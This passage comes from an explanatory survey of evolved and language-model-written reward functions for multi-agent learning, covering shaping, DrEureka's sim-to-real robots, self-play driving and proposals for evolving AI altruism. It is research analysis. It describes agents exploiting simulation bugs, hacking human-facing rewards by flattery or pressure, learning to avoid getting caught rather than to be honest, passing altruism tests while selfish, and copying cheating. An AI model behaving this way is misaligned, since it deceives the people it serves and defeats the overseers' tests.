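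This guarantee covers the ranking of policies, but not which policy an agent finds in the time available. The hand-written foraging reward in Urgun and Gungor's experiments had this form, with a potential based on the distance to the nearest food. Compared with training on the task score alone, it nearly doubled the average score during training, but the final score was slightly lower (0.664 against 0.704, a difference well within chance). Agents were rewarded for approaching their own nearest food even when this took the pair further from food they could collect together.

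Urgun and Gungor note that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of the original task when there are several agents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Because of the cancellation, shaping changes an agent's total reward by a fixed amount whatever the others do, so it doesn't change how much the agent would gain or lose by switching policies. If there are several equilibria, shaping can still affect which one the agents learn.

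The same property makes potential-based shaping useless for making selfish agents cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is both players refusing to help, and this remains true under any potential. The reward functions that Wang and colleagues evolved for Cleanup could produce cooperation because they changed what each agent gained from helping. A reward function that does this cannot be guaranteed to preserve the original incentives.

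Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, built a language-model search around shaping of this form. The model cannot write arbitrary code. It sets the overall strength $\beta$ of the shaping and the weights $w_k$ of six ready-made components, such as approaching food, exploring the map and dividing targets between agents:

$$r_t^{\text{shape}} = \beta\,[\gamma\,\Phi(\tilde{s}_{t+1}) - \Phi(\tilde{s}_t)], \qquad \Phi(\tilde{s}) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(\tilde{s})$$

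Each $\phi_k$ measures one component. One language model diagnoses what is going wrong in training, and a second proposes new settings. At two points during training, the program makes seven copies of the agents. Six train briefly with different proposals, and one continues with the existing reward. Under a fixed rule, the program adopts a proposal only if the agents trained with it beat the unchanged copy on the original task score. In the run that Wu and colleagues examine in detail, the program adopted a proposal at the first point and kept the existing reward at the second.

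They tested the method on five foraging tasks with two learning algorithms, and it had the highest average score during training in nine of the ten combinations. In the hardest task, three agents look for four food items on a 15-by-15 grid. With one algorithm, the method averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a reward that a language model chose once and 0.42 without shaping. With the other algorithm, every method failed almost completely.

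The comparison favours LLM-ALSO in two ways. In most settings, the final training run lasts 2.05 million steps for every method, but LLM-ALSO's 14 trial copies use another 4.2 million. Its reported scores also come from the sequence of winning copies, so a copy that wins by luck raises the result. Urgun and Gungor avoided this second problem by training again from scratch on fresh seeds.

Even this restricted search gives up the formal guarantee. The symbol $\tilde{s}$ stands for the state together with a record of recent events, such as failed attempts to collect food, and Wu and colleagues do not assume that the guarantee still holds with this record added. A free-form program has no such guarantee, since it can reward any event every time it occurs. The designer then has to rely on the task score, which reveals an exploit only if the exploit lowers the score during the tests. But Urgun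 and Gungor's best foraging reward was a free-form program, and it scored higher than the potential-based reward it started from.

### Is reward engineering over?

Su and colleagues argue that writing reward functions by hand is becoming obsolete in multi-agent systems. They expect people to describe what they want in ordinary language, and a language model to turn the description into a reward function and revise it as the agents change. They cite Eureka as evidence, but acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. They propose five experiments but don't run them, and they expect human engineers to keep refining model-written rewards in the near term.

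They predict that model-written rewards will come close to expert ones in difficult coordination tasks and take a tenth of the time to design. Urgun and Gungor's results are relevant to the first part of that prediction. The Eureka-style search did far better than the hand-written reward in Asymmetric Advantages, but in Forced Coordination it only matched the hand-written reward, which was its starting point. The agent without diagnostics did worse than the hand-written reward, but it had started from the flawed built-in shaping. The best results needed diagnostics that people had designed for each task, and LLM-ALSO needed people to define its six components. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models (2026)* also notes that earlier language-model methods often require human feedback or extensive search.

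Language models therefore now write much of the reward code, but people still have to define success. The benchmarks in these studies came with a task score. A designer who wants simulated agents to treat one another well would have to create one. Su and colleagues point out that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of one another's way or actively helping. A language model could write a reward function for each meaning, but the search would need a fitness measure that favours the meaning the designer intended.

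## What can a system not learn from an unrealistic simulation?

Even a fitness measure that matches the designer's aim exactly can only score what agents do in the simulation. A simulation gap is a difference between the simulated world and the real one that changes which behaviour works. Such gaps can cause three separate failures:

- The simulation omits something, so selection never tests the part of the reward function that concerns it.
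- The simulation gets something wrong, so selection favours reward functions whose agents exploit the error.
- The simulation covers too narrow a range of conditions, so a reward function that works within that range fails outside it.

### What the simulation leaves out

Researchers nearly always evolve robot controllers in environments that Lehman calls "closed-world and spartan". A typical one is a walled arena containing only what the task needs, such as a light switch or some tokens to collect. A robot that evolved there might knock over a vase when crossing a real office, because breaking things never lowered a robot's fitness in the arena.

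An invented example shows what can happen to the reward function itself. Suppose it has two weights:

$$r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is the number of food items the agent eats in a step, and $x_2$ is the number of vases it breaks. The simulation contains no vases, so $x_2$ is always zero. Agents with a $w_2$ of −2, 0 or 2 therefore receive the same rewards, learn equally well and have the same number of offspring. Selection may keep $w_1$ close to 1, but only mutation changes $w_2$.

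Let each generation add a random number to $w_2$, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances of independent changes add up, so after $n$ generations the standard deviation of the total change is

$$0.1\sqrt{n}$$

After 400 generations, the standard deviation of the weight is 0.1 × √400 = 2. If the weight started at zero and mutations are normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that it is above 1, so that breaking a vase brings more reward than eating an item of food. There is also a 31% chance that it is below −1, which would make the agent avoid vases, again only by chance.

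The drift has no effect until an agent learns from this reward function in a world with vases. An agent that stops learning before it leaves the simulation never uses $w_2$, but its policy has no experience of vases either. Metoyer's free reset, which was absent from his search, had a similar effect.

Drift can also be much faster than in this example. Kanagawa and Doya drew their mutations from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, so the sum of $n$ such mutations has a scale of 0.02$n$. After 400 generations, about the length of their runs, half of all unselected weights would have moved more than 8 from their starting values if the program did not keep them between −10 and 10.

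Selection does not need to be strong to prevent this. Suppose the simulation does contain vases, and selection removes 5% of the distance between $w_2$ and its best value in each generation. The standard deviation then settles at

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}} \approx 0.32$$

But including something in the simulation is not always enough. Agents in Kanagawa and Doya's world could eat poor food, yet the weight on it remained unstable. Repeating the evolution is a useful check because agents in one population share ancestors, so their weights can agree by chance. If a weight's sign differs between separate runs, selection may have had little effect on it.

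A designer could also fix untested weights at zero. That stops the drift, but it leaves the agent indifferent to vases, so it will break one that stands in its way. Lehman suggests adding fragile objects and hazards such as deep holes to simulated worlds, but this helps only with dangers that designers think of. He also discusses trusting a reward function only in situations like those it was designed for, an idea from work on *Inverse Reward Design*. When something unfamiliar appears, the agent could ask a person for guidance or hand control to a policy known to be safe. Designers then don't have to list everything the simulation lacks, but the agent has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

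### What the simulation gets wrong

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran into simulation errors when they moved from the simulated robots of *Eureka* to physical ones. In *DrEureka*, they explain that a robot can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A penalty on motor force lowers that score, so the search tends to favour reward functions without the penalty.

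They tested this on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, which had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. A policy trained with Eureka's original method failed to walk, with an average speed of zero. They then added safety instructions to the prompt, asking for a steady torso and smooth leg movements within the joints' limits. With the resulting reward function, the robot averaged 1.21 metres per second. Neither policy had trained with varied physics, so the improvement came from the reward function.

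The new reward function multiplies five terms:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|z-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5d} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1\Delta}$$

- $v$ is the robot's forward speed in metres per second.
- $z$ is the height of its torso in metres.
- $d$ measures how far the torso tilts.
- $L$ is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise.
- $\Delta$ is the size of the change in the robot's commands since the last step.

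Each term is at most 1 and the terms are multiplied together, so the robot cannot make up for an unsafe movement with more speed. If it runs at exactly 2 metres per second but pushes one joint past its limit, its reward for that step is 0. If the terms were added instead, it would lose only one point out of five.

The score used to select reward functions still measured only how close the robot came to its target speed. The language model included safety terms because it was instructed to, and selection on that score did not directly favor them. A search by random mutation with the same score would have lacked this protection.

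Designers can guard against a simulation error if they know about it. In another task, a robot hand with 16 joints had to rotate a cube. The simulation sometimes measured extreme rotation speeds that were not real, so Ma and colleagues told the language model to aim for only 0.25 radians per second, and going faster did not raise the selection score. On the physical hand, DrEureka's policies turned the cube by 4.67 radians in 20 seconds on average, compared with 3.24 radians for a policy with a human-written reward. However, DrEureka's policies sometimes dropped the cube, and the policy with the human-written reward did not.

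### What lies outside the training range

A simulation can be accurate but still cover too few situations. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that trained against a single standard opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1. The agent lost by 0.7 to 14.3 against another that had trained by self-play (against copies of itself). The researchers had hoped that randomly varied practice inside the agent's own model of the game would prepare it for new opponents, but it did not.

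What a system can learn also depends on the range of places in the simulation. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars by self-play on different numbers of traffic scenes. Each scene takes its roads, starting positions and destinations from a 9-second recording of real traffic. The reward function always gave 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

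The researchers tested the cars among replayed human drivers in 200 especially difficult scenes not used in training. Cars trained on 10 scenes caused a collision in 46.2% of the tests. The rate fell to 29.9% with 100 scenes, 7.6% with 1,000 and 4.1% with 10,000. It was 4.9% with 50,000, so by then something other than the number of scenes was limiting the cars. The reward function described the task equally well in every case, and a search that judged it by performance in the 10 training scenes could not have detected the high collision rate in new scenes.

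### How random variation helps

Engineers often deal with a simulation's errors and narrow ranges through domain randomisation, in which each training run or episode uses new random values for settings such as friction, weight and motor strength. In the optimal reward framework, this widens the distribution $P$ from which the program draws environments. Engineers hope the real world will then resemble another draw from $P$.

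Suppose an exploit scores 10 wherever a certain error in the simulated friction occurs and 0 elsewhere, while ordinary walking scores 6 everywhere. With a single friction setting that contains the error, the exploit scores higher. If the settings vary and the exploit works in a fraction $q$ of them, its average score is $10q$, so ordinary walking scores higher when $q$ is below 0.6, and selection favours reward functions that lead to it. But if every version of the simulation contains the same error, $q$ is 1 and variation makes no difference. Varying the friction also doesn't help a system learn about an object that is missing from every version.

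Choosing the ranges is difficult, because a policy may learn nothing useful if conditions vary too much. DrEureka does it in four steps:

1. It trains a policy in the standard simulation with the new reward function.
2. It changes one physical setting at a time and records the values at which this policy still works.
3. It gives these limits to the language model, which chooses the settings to vary and a range for each.
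4. It trains new policies with 16 different choices of ranges.

For example, the program tried changing gravity by up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction. The first policy could handle changes of up to 1, and in one case the language model chose 0.2, which was enough to imitate slight slopes.

The table shows how the four-legged robot did on the physical track.

| Reward function | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
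|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instructions | Fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Varied over the full limits from step 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Varied over ranges chosen within those limits | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Varied over ranges chosen without those limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Written by people | Varied over ranges chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

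The speeds varied by up to about 0.45 between trials, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the failure in the fifth row is clear, and it shows that badly chosen variation was worse than none. Of the 16 policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously, often setting off the robot's power protection, and the team counted them as zero.

Ma and colleagues could not use simulation scores to identify the best of the 16 policies in the fourth row, because each had been trained under different conditions. They tested all 16 on the real robot, where the best one reached 1.83 metres per second. Testing a walking robot in the real world takes a short track and some care, but it would be much harder to test a reward function meant to govern how agents treat people.

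A policy trained in an inaccurate simulation can still work in the real world. In the last experiment, the same robot learned to balance on a yoga ball. The simulated ball was rigid, while the real one was hollow, bouncy and soft. The team told the language model about this difference before it chose the ranges. The robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 in simulation, where random pushes and changing physics made the task harder. The real robot also had a loose strap for support in these tests. Outdoors, the policy kept the robot on the ball for over four minutes.

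### Driving policies trained among simulated drivers

Self-play driving is stronger evidence that agents can learn from an artificial society. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. Up to 150 simulated road users shared each world, and one neural network controlled all of them. They drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

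The team then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. Two of these, nuPlan and Waymax, recreate scenes from recorded real traffic, while CARLA uses scenes that people designed. The policy beat the best previous system on each benchmark, although those systems were specialized. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed all of them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a benchmark car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with vehicles or people already overlapping.

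The training varied much more than the physics:

- **Roads:** The eight maps appeared in 128 stretched, skewed and mirrored versions.
- **Vehicles:** Their length ranged from 0.8 to 7 metres, and they differed in how they responded to steering and acceleration.
- **Traffic lights:** Their timing was random, some were missing, and in 20% of episodes none worked.
- **Rewards:** Each agent had its own reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic.
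- **Mistakes:** Up to 5% of agents sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

No agent could see the others' reward weights, so each had to learn to deal with drivers it could not predict. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the varied traffic lights helped significantly on benchmarks such as nuPlan, where the lights' recorded state is often wrong.

They also spent a long time fixing bugs in the simulation. As the policy improved, real driving mistakes became so rare that bugs caused most of the remaining collisions and departures from the road. Some road maps had gaps less than a millimetre wide between lanes, and the program counted a car that touched one as off the road. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their failures and fixed the bugs behind them, and each round also improved the benchmark results. In a search for reward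 functions, such bugs would distort fitness scores most when the candidates are good and the real differences between them are small.

The team deliberately made red lights in the simulation unrealistically short, limiting them to 10 seconds in training. An agent that discounts future reward loses value by waiting, so realistic lights could teach it to run them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.3 seconds, for example, a reward at the destination keeps 72% of its value after a wait of 10 seconds, but only 13% after a minute. The policy still waited at longer red lights in the benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to the way it reacts to the current scene.

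These results are evidence about policies more than about evolved rewards. People designed the reward function, which has nine terms for things such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. The weights varied at random to create different drivers, with no selection among them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward function minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues cite it as an example of laborious reward design.

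The benchmarks are also simulations. In nuPlan and Waymax, simple rules control the other cars, even where they start from real positions or follow a real driver's path. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, without having to find them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet make claims about driving in the physical world.

### Adding a little real data

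Newer work corrects the simulation with recordings of people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers, and it adds a reward signal from a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues used far less data. They first trained a simple policy to imitate a small sample of human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play with an extra penalty:

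$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\, \|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big) \right]$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}$ is the usual objective, which falls as the policy learns to collect more reward. $\tau$ is the imitating policy, $\pi$ is the new policy, and $o$ is what a car observes. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and is large when $\pi$ rarely chooses an action that $\tau$ often chooses. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, was 0.075.

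The table shows how often cars driving among replayed human drivers caused a collision in 10,000 ordinary scenes. The imitation results come from SMART, an existing system that learns mainly from recordings.

| Human driving used | Imitation (SMART) | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
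| 52 days | 1.6% | Not tested |

Half an hour of recorded human driving cut collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly helped. The recordings alone could not have taught the cars to drive, since a policy that only imitated them completed just 37% of its journeys without colliding or leaving the road. They mainly changed the cars' driving style. Cars trained without human data swerved through narrow gaps and took an average of 38 steps to finish. Adding the data raised the average to 64 steps, and the cars kept a greater distance and gave way more often.

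The replayed drivers followed their recordings whatever the policy did, so this test does not show how people would respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how well the results carry over to real roads. The penalty also acts on the policy and leaves the reward function unchanged, so another agent trained on the same reward without the human data could learn the old habits.

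DrEureka's robots and the cars in both self-play studies learned their policies in simulation and did not keep learning from their reward functions in the real world. A reward weight that had drifted during evolution would have had no effect on them there, so their success is little evidence that an evolved reward function would be safe to learn from outside the simulation.

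## Would goodwill evolved among simulated agents extend to people?

The simulated cars in the last section had to avoid hitting people, which a designer can write into a reward function in one line. Some researchers hope for much more. They think a simulated society could produce AI that cares about others, and that its care would extend to people once it left the simulation. Three proposals describe how this might work. They differ in what they leave to evolution, learning and tests, and none evolves a reward function as Wang and colleagues did for Cleanup.

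### Cannell's closed worlds

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) proposes raising human-level AI systems in closed simulations, or "simboxes", to see how they treat one another. He defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world in the direction other agents would steer it if they could.

Each agent starts out selfish. It seeks empowerment, which roughly means control over what can happen next. A common definition is

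$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the resulting state, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the result. The agent's empowerment is the highest value of $I$ that any way of choosing actions, $p(a)$, can give. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment. If someone locks a door so that it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. Cannell considers a drive of this kind necessary because it gets an agent to learn before it has any more specific goal.

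An agent that grows up among others has to predict them, so it learns what they want. Cannell thinks any capable agent in a social world will learn this without special help. The design then gradually replaces the agent's selfish goal with a weighted average of other agents' goals:

$$U = \sum_j w_j\,\hat{U}_j$$

$\hat{U}_j$ is the agent's estimate of how well things are going by agent $j$'s own standards, and $w_j$ is how much it cares about $j$. The agent can also aim at the others' empowerment, which is easier to estimate than their particular wishes. An agent with this aim would unlock the door for them. But people sometimes want fewer options. If a gambler asks a casino to ban him, an agent that maximised his empowerment would try to get him back in.

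The difficult step is connecting the estimates to the goal. The estimates form somewhere among billions of artificial neurons, and designers can't know in advance where. Cannell suggests that brains make the connection with a crude inborn circuit that detects roughly the same thing as the learned one. The two circuits tend to fire together, which allows them to become connected. Programmers could instead train some agents first, find the relevant circuits with debugging tools, and build copies into later agents. In animals, the connection has to form during a limited period early in life, and it can go wrong if the surroundings are unusual. For example, a gosling that hatches among people may follow a person instead of a goose.

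Researchers would try many agent designs and keep the ones whose agents behave best, so the designs evolve through human selection. The agents learn about their world and one another during their lives, and researchers test their altruism at the end. Panels of human judges score how agents act when their choices affect others. In the hardest test, an agent that has won power over its world must either give up its life to resurrect and empower all the others or rule forever at their expense. The other agents can also act as judges, by choosing which of several finished worlds they would like to be resurrected in.

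The test fails if the agents know about it, so Cannell would set it in a world without computers, with magic in place of technology, and without the ideas the agents would need to suspect a simulation. He also wants to avoid religions in which a god rewards kindness after death, because they would give selfish believers a reason to act kindly.

Agents never receive the judges' scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges. But the scores still decide which designs survive, so selection can still favor selfish designs that pass the test. Suppose 10% of 1,000 designs are altruistic and 90% of those pass, while 5% of the selfish designs also pass. Then 90 altruistic and 45 selfish designs survive, so a third of the survivors are selfish. A second test with the same pass rates but unrelated errors would leave 81 altruistic designs and about two selfish ones. But if the 45 selfish designs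 passed because nothing in the simulated world was worth betraying others for, a second test in a similar world would remove few of them.

Cannell expects judges to catch such cases by reading the agents' thoughts, though he says that doing this for every important decision may take too many resources. Results alone can mislead. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, language models from 21 families played more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to fool the rest of the crew. Ratings based on wins reflected how well the crew detected impostors, but did not reflect the impostors' deception at all.

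Available computing power also limits what a simbox can test. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents, but only if they shared most of their skills and memories. Near-copies are the easiest agents to make cooperative, since under Hamilton's rule selection favours helping when relatedness $r$ is close to 1. Their kindness to one another is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat strangers. Cannell would spread 100 copies of a mind over 100 parallel worlds, which avoids this problem but leaves fewer agents in each world.

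### A world of unequal agents

ozb, a forum user, starts from the idea that an agent might respect weaker agents if it wants stronger ones to respect it. In ozb's simulated world, agents differ greatly in intelligence, and nearly every agent can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. Getting food takes cooperation, and a group of weaker agents can defeat a stronger one.

A second post, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, gives each agent a language model and a smaller "conscience", which chooses actions and learns by reinforcement. Food is plentiful, and disease rather than hunger limits the population, so agents have little reason to fight over resources. Some agents are "copyable", as an AI would be, and can return after death with their memories and grudges, perhaps attached to a smarter language model. Others stand in for people and cannot be copied, and whenever one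 of them dies, every agent loses reward. Agents also have visible traits unrelated to their behaviour, which is meant to teach them not to discriminate by appearance.

Here the designer writes the reward function and the rules of the world, and the conscience learns or evolves. ozb would allow the conscience to stay fixed after training and supply goals to the rest of the system, which could keep updating its beliefs.

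The plan depends on why agents behave well. Suppose an agent gains $g$ by exploiting a weaker one, and with probability $p$ a stronger agent finds out and makes it lose $L$. Exploitation pays if

$$g > pL$$

If an agent gains $g = 1$ by mistreating others and loses $L = 10$ when punished for it, mistreatment benefits the agent only when the chance of punishment, $p$, is below 10%. The simulation keeps $p$ high by design. In the real world, an AI might conclude that nobody stronger will ever judge it, and then only an agent that values others for their own sake would still treat them well. ozb wants agents to develop such values by never letting them assume that they are the smartest. By Cannell's reasoning, expecting judgement from someone stronger would spoil a test of altruism, because it gives selfish agents a reason to be kind, as belief in divine judgement does.

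A commenter objected that the shared penalty for deaths doesn't deter killing if it is smaller than the killer's gain. Suppose an agent gains 5 by killing a non-copyable agent. If every agent loses 8 for the death, nobody gains by killing. If every agent loses 3, the killer still has a net gain of 2, while the penalties across a population of 100 total 300. The second case is a social dilemma, and the commenter expected it to produce a stable minority of rogues who escape punishment, much like criminals in human societies. ozb agreed, but thought this outcome could be made better than any plausible alternative.

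### Softmax's organic alignment

*Align to flourish*, from Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's research company Softmax, describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing, as the cells of a body do. Softmax contrasts this with control by rules or orders, which it expects to work worse as AI becomes smarter than whoever gives the orders.

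Softmax plans to start with reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds. Once agents can align with one another in small groups, each group would act as a single, more capable agent and learn to align with other groups. Softmax intends to repeat this at larger scales until the agents can align with people.

Its open-source simulation, Metta AI, is a grid world in which agents collect diamonds, turn them into energy, and spend the energy at an altar for reward. They can also share resources, attack one another to steal them, or raise shields. Each agent receives part of the reward of its "kin". The designers can assign each pair of agents a random kinship score or sort agents into teams and clans. Bloomin writes in *Metta Learning* that kin selection in biology inspired this reward sharing. He hopes that agents will keep learning because they have to adapt to one another's changing minds.

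Softmax's *Media* describes this kind of work as using multi-agent reinforcement learning "to evolve cooperation". But in Metta AI's published design, the agents learn policies from rewards that people set up, much like the hand-written rewards for relatedness described earlier. A form of mate selection, in which agents would give something up to share future rewards, is only planned.

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) explains what Softmax wants to add to the training of language models. It starts from an online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red do. Red is the safe choice for an individual, but if 40% of people press blue, they die, whereas if 60% do, nobody dies. Agarwal reports that language models tend to choose blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason at length,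 though small changes to the prompt can alter their answers. Agarwal suggests that training on mathematics and code teaches models to treat other people's choices as fixed.

As a remedy, Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution". Agents would train in worlds with real bargaining, reputations and shared institutions, and receive reward for reasoning well about others and finding ways to cooperate that last. Agarwal gives no formula for this reward. A formula would have to specify whose cooperation counts, because a group can cooperate well at the expense of outsiders. Agarwal acknowledges that human societies have produced slavery and factory farming, and that competing AI agents might get better at betraying others and hiding their motives.

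Softmax's *Writing* lists two further essays from October 2026, both by Bloomin and Shear. One, *Origins of Trust*, assumes that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from.

| Proposal | What evolves | What agents learn | What remains for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | Agent designs, selected by researchers | What others want, and to care about it | Whether agents are altruistic when they have power |
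| ozb | Possibly the conscience, under fixed rewards | How to treat stronger and weaker agents | Whether good treatment extends to people |
| Softmax | No reward functions in Metta AI's published design | Policies for living with kin and strangers | Whether the agents can align with people |

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes doubts that evolving rewards among simulated agents would solve the problem. A search can only choose from the reward functions its designers include, and if all of those functions lead to bad behaviour, the one that scores best will too.

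He suspects this applies to any reward that depends only on visible behaviour and its results. If an agent loses reward whenever someone catches it lying, it learns not to get caught, and searching over penalties will not find one that makes it honest. Most of the evolved rewards described so far are of this type. Kanagawa and Doya's agents, for example, could evolve a reward for seeing their own kind, but no setting of their weights would reward an agent because another was doing well.

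A reward function that leads an AI to care about other AIs may still leave it indifferent to people. In Cannell's equation, the weight $w_j$ could be large for every simulated agent and zero for every human. If the simulation contains no humans, such an AI behaves the same there as one that also cares about people, so selection cannot favor one over the other.

Rewards based on kinship have the same gap, because a person has no simulated genotype and belongs to no clan in a grid world. A designer would have to decide how closely related people are to the agents, and that decision, which evolution did not shape, would determine how the agents treat people.

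The reward network that Wang and colleagues evolved for Cleanup received each player's recent game reward as an exact number, and no such number exists for a person. A designer would have to substitute something measurable, such as ratings or smiles, which an agent could raise by flattery or pressure. Even if a reward for other agents' success is hard to hack in simulation, it may therefore be easy to hack among people.

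ozb acknowledges much of this, and calls it a key danger that good treatment of other agents might not transfer to humans. People are different from simulated agents, and they may also seem aggressive, since they kill AI systems. In addition, an AI that values happy AIs might create more of them instead of treating the existing ones well. It could not have learned to avoid this in a simulation where creating new agents was impossible.

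Byrnes also points out that an agent that keeps learning will be reshaped by the real world. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 for an act of help, because simulated partners always returned the favour, and 5 for acting selfishly. People return favours less often, so helping them actually brings 2. If the agent corrects a tenth of its error each time, its estimate after $n$ acts of help is

$$2 + 8 \times 0.9^{n}$$

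This falls below 5 after ten acts, and the agent then prefers to be selfish.

The outcome can differ if goodwill is part of the reward function. Suppose the agent also gets a reward of 4 for helping, whatever it gets in return. Its estimate then settles at 6 and stays above 5, so the agent keeps helping. An evolved reward could therefore preserve goodwill better than a learned habit, as long as the agent recognises what it does for people as help. If it doesn't recognise this, the extra reward disappears and the estimate falls to 2 as before.

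### Byrnes's alternative

Byrnes would rather work out the drives that make most people care about others and write a reward function with a similar effect. He believes that these drives are inborn and that they respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens. A person can feel bad at the thought of a friend in pain, even if nobody is watching and the friend will never find out. Unlike a penalty for getting caught, a reward of this kind would still apply when an agent could escape detection.

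Such a drive has to detect when a thought concerns someone who matters. Byrnes thinks the brain starts with simple signs, such as faces and voices, and learns from them to recognise when it is thinking about a person. But the resulting sympathy does not match any clear moral boundary. People feel sorry for toys and cartoon characters, and sometimes feel nothing for enemies. An AI with similar drives might come to care about chatbots but not people, depending on which signs the programmers chose and whom the AI met while it was learning.

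This is close to Cannell's problem of connecting learned estimates of others' wishes to the agent's goal. Solving either one requires a crude signal that points to the right part of a learned model, and the result depends on early experience. An agent that grows up only among simulated creatures might attach its care to them, as a gosling can attach to a person. Byrnes and Cannell disagree mainly about where to get the signal. Byrnes wants to understand how it works in people first, whereas Cannell would copy a circuit from an earlier agent and rely on tests to find the designs that work.

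### The proponents' replies

Cannell wants agents that recognise and empower others of any kind, so that they would treat people as one more kind. If the simulations include many sorts of agents with different goals, a design that helps only one sort should do badly. Varying the agents is like varying friction in a robot simulation, and both help only if the variation covers the differences that matter. Agents that have met many kinds of simulated creature may still have learned to care only about beings that think at their own speed or can repay them.

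Researchers would mainly take a design from the simbox and use it to train a new agent in the real world, where it could learn about people directly. That partly answers the worry that the AI would know only other AIs, but it also means that the tests would not have examined the agent that people would live with. Cannell argues that advanced AI will resemble people because it will grow up with human culture, but his test agents must know almost nothing of that culture, or they might realise they are in a simulation.

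The proponents also appeal to human altruism. Evolution never selected people for kindness as such, yet many help strangers. Cannell concludes that if evolution could align minds approximately, designers can do so too, and do it better. He would be satisfied with AI as altruistic as the kindest people, even if it weren't perfectly aligned. ozb adds that genuine altruism is hard to fake, so having some is an advantage where cooperation is well rewarded. A designer could make cooperation even more rewarding than it was for human ancestors.

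Human altruism shows that some combination of inborn drives and upbringing can produce care for strangers, but not that a search over a few simulated rewards would find one. It is also mostly evidence about how people treat other people. If AI becomes much more capable than humans, a closer comparison is how people treat other species. Many people love their pets and give money to protect wild animals, but factory farming continues, and few people would delay construction to save a nest of beetles.

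Shear answers the worry about continued learning differently. He told McKenzie, in *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* (2025), that an AI must keep learning to stay aligned, because families, communities and countries keep changing. A model that stops learning after training cannot keep up with these changes. He wants many AI systems, each growing up among particular people and coming to care about them, and through them about the larger groups they belong to. People would have to care about the AI systems in return, since an AI that people treat as a tool will correctly infer that it is not part of the group.

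Including people in the training this way would address Byrnes's second objection more directly than a closed simulation can. But nobody yet knows how to keep such a system learning indefinitely. Shear says learning systems eventually lose what they have learned or become rigid, and he expects these AI systems to age and have successors. He also accepts that some will turn harmful, as cells become cancerous, and relies on the other systems to contain them. In the experiments, however, agents copied one another's cheating, which gives some reason to doubt that the other systems would contain the harmful ones.

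ozb's fixed conscience avoids being reshaped by the world, at the price of keeping whatever mistakes the simulation taught it. If it learned that only beings with a certain signal count as non-copyable, later experience with people could not correct it.

### Partners the agents have never met

Researchers have not tested whether evolved goodwill extends to people, but they have tested whether agents trained with one another can work with people. Self-play training can prepare an agent well for strangers in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that has found an optimal strategy. In cooperative games, however, a partner who does something unexpected can ruin the result.

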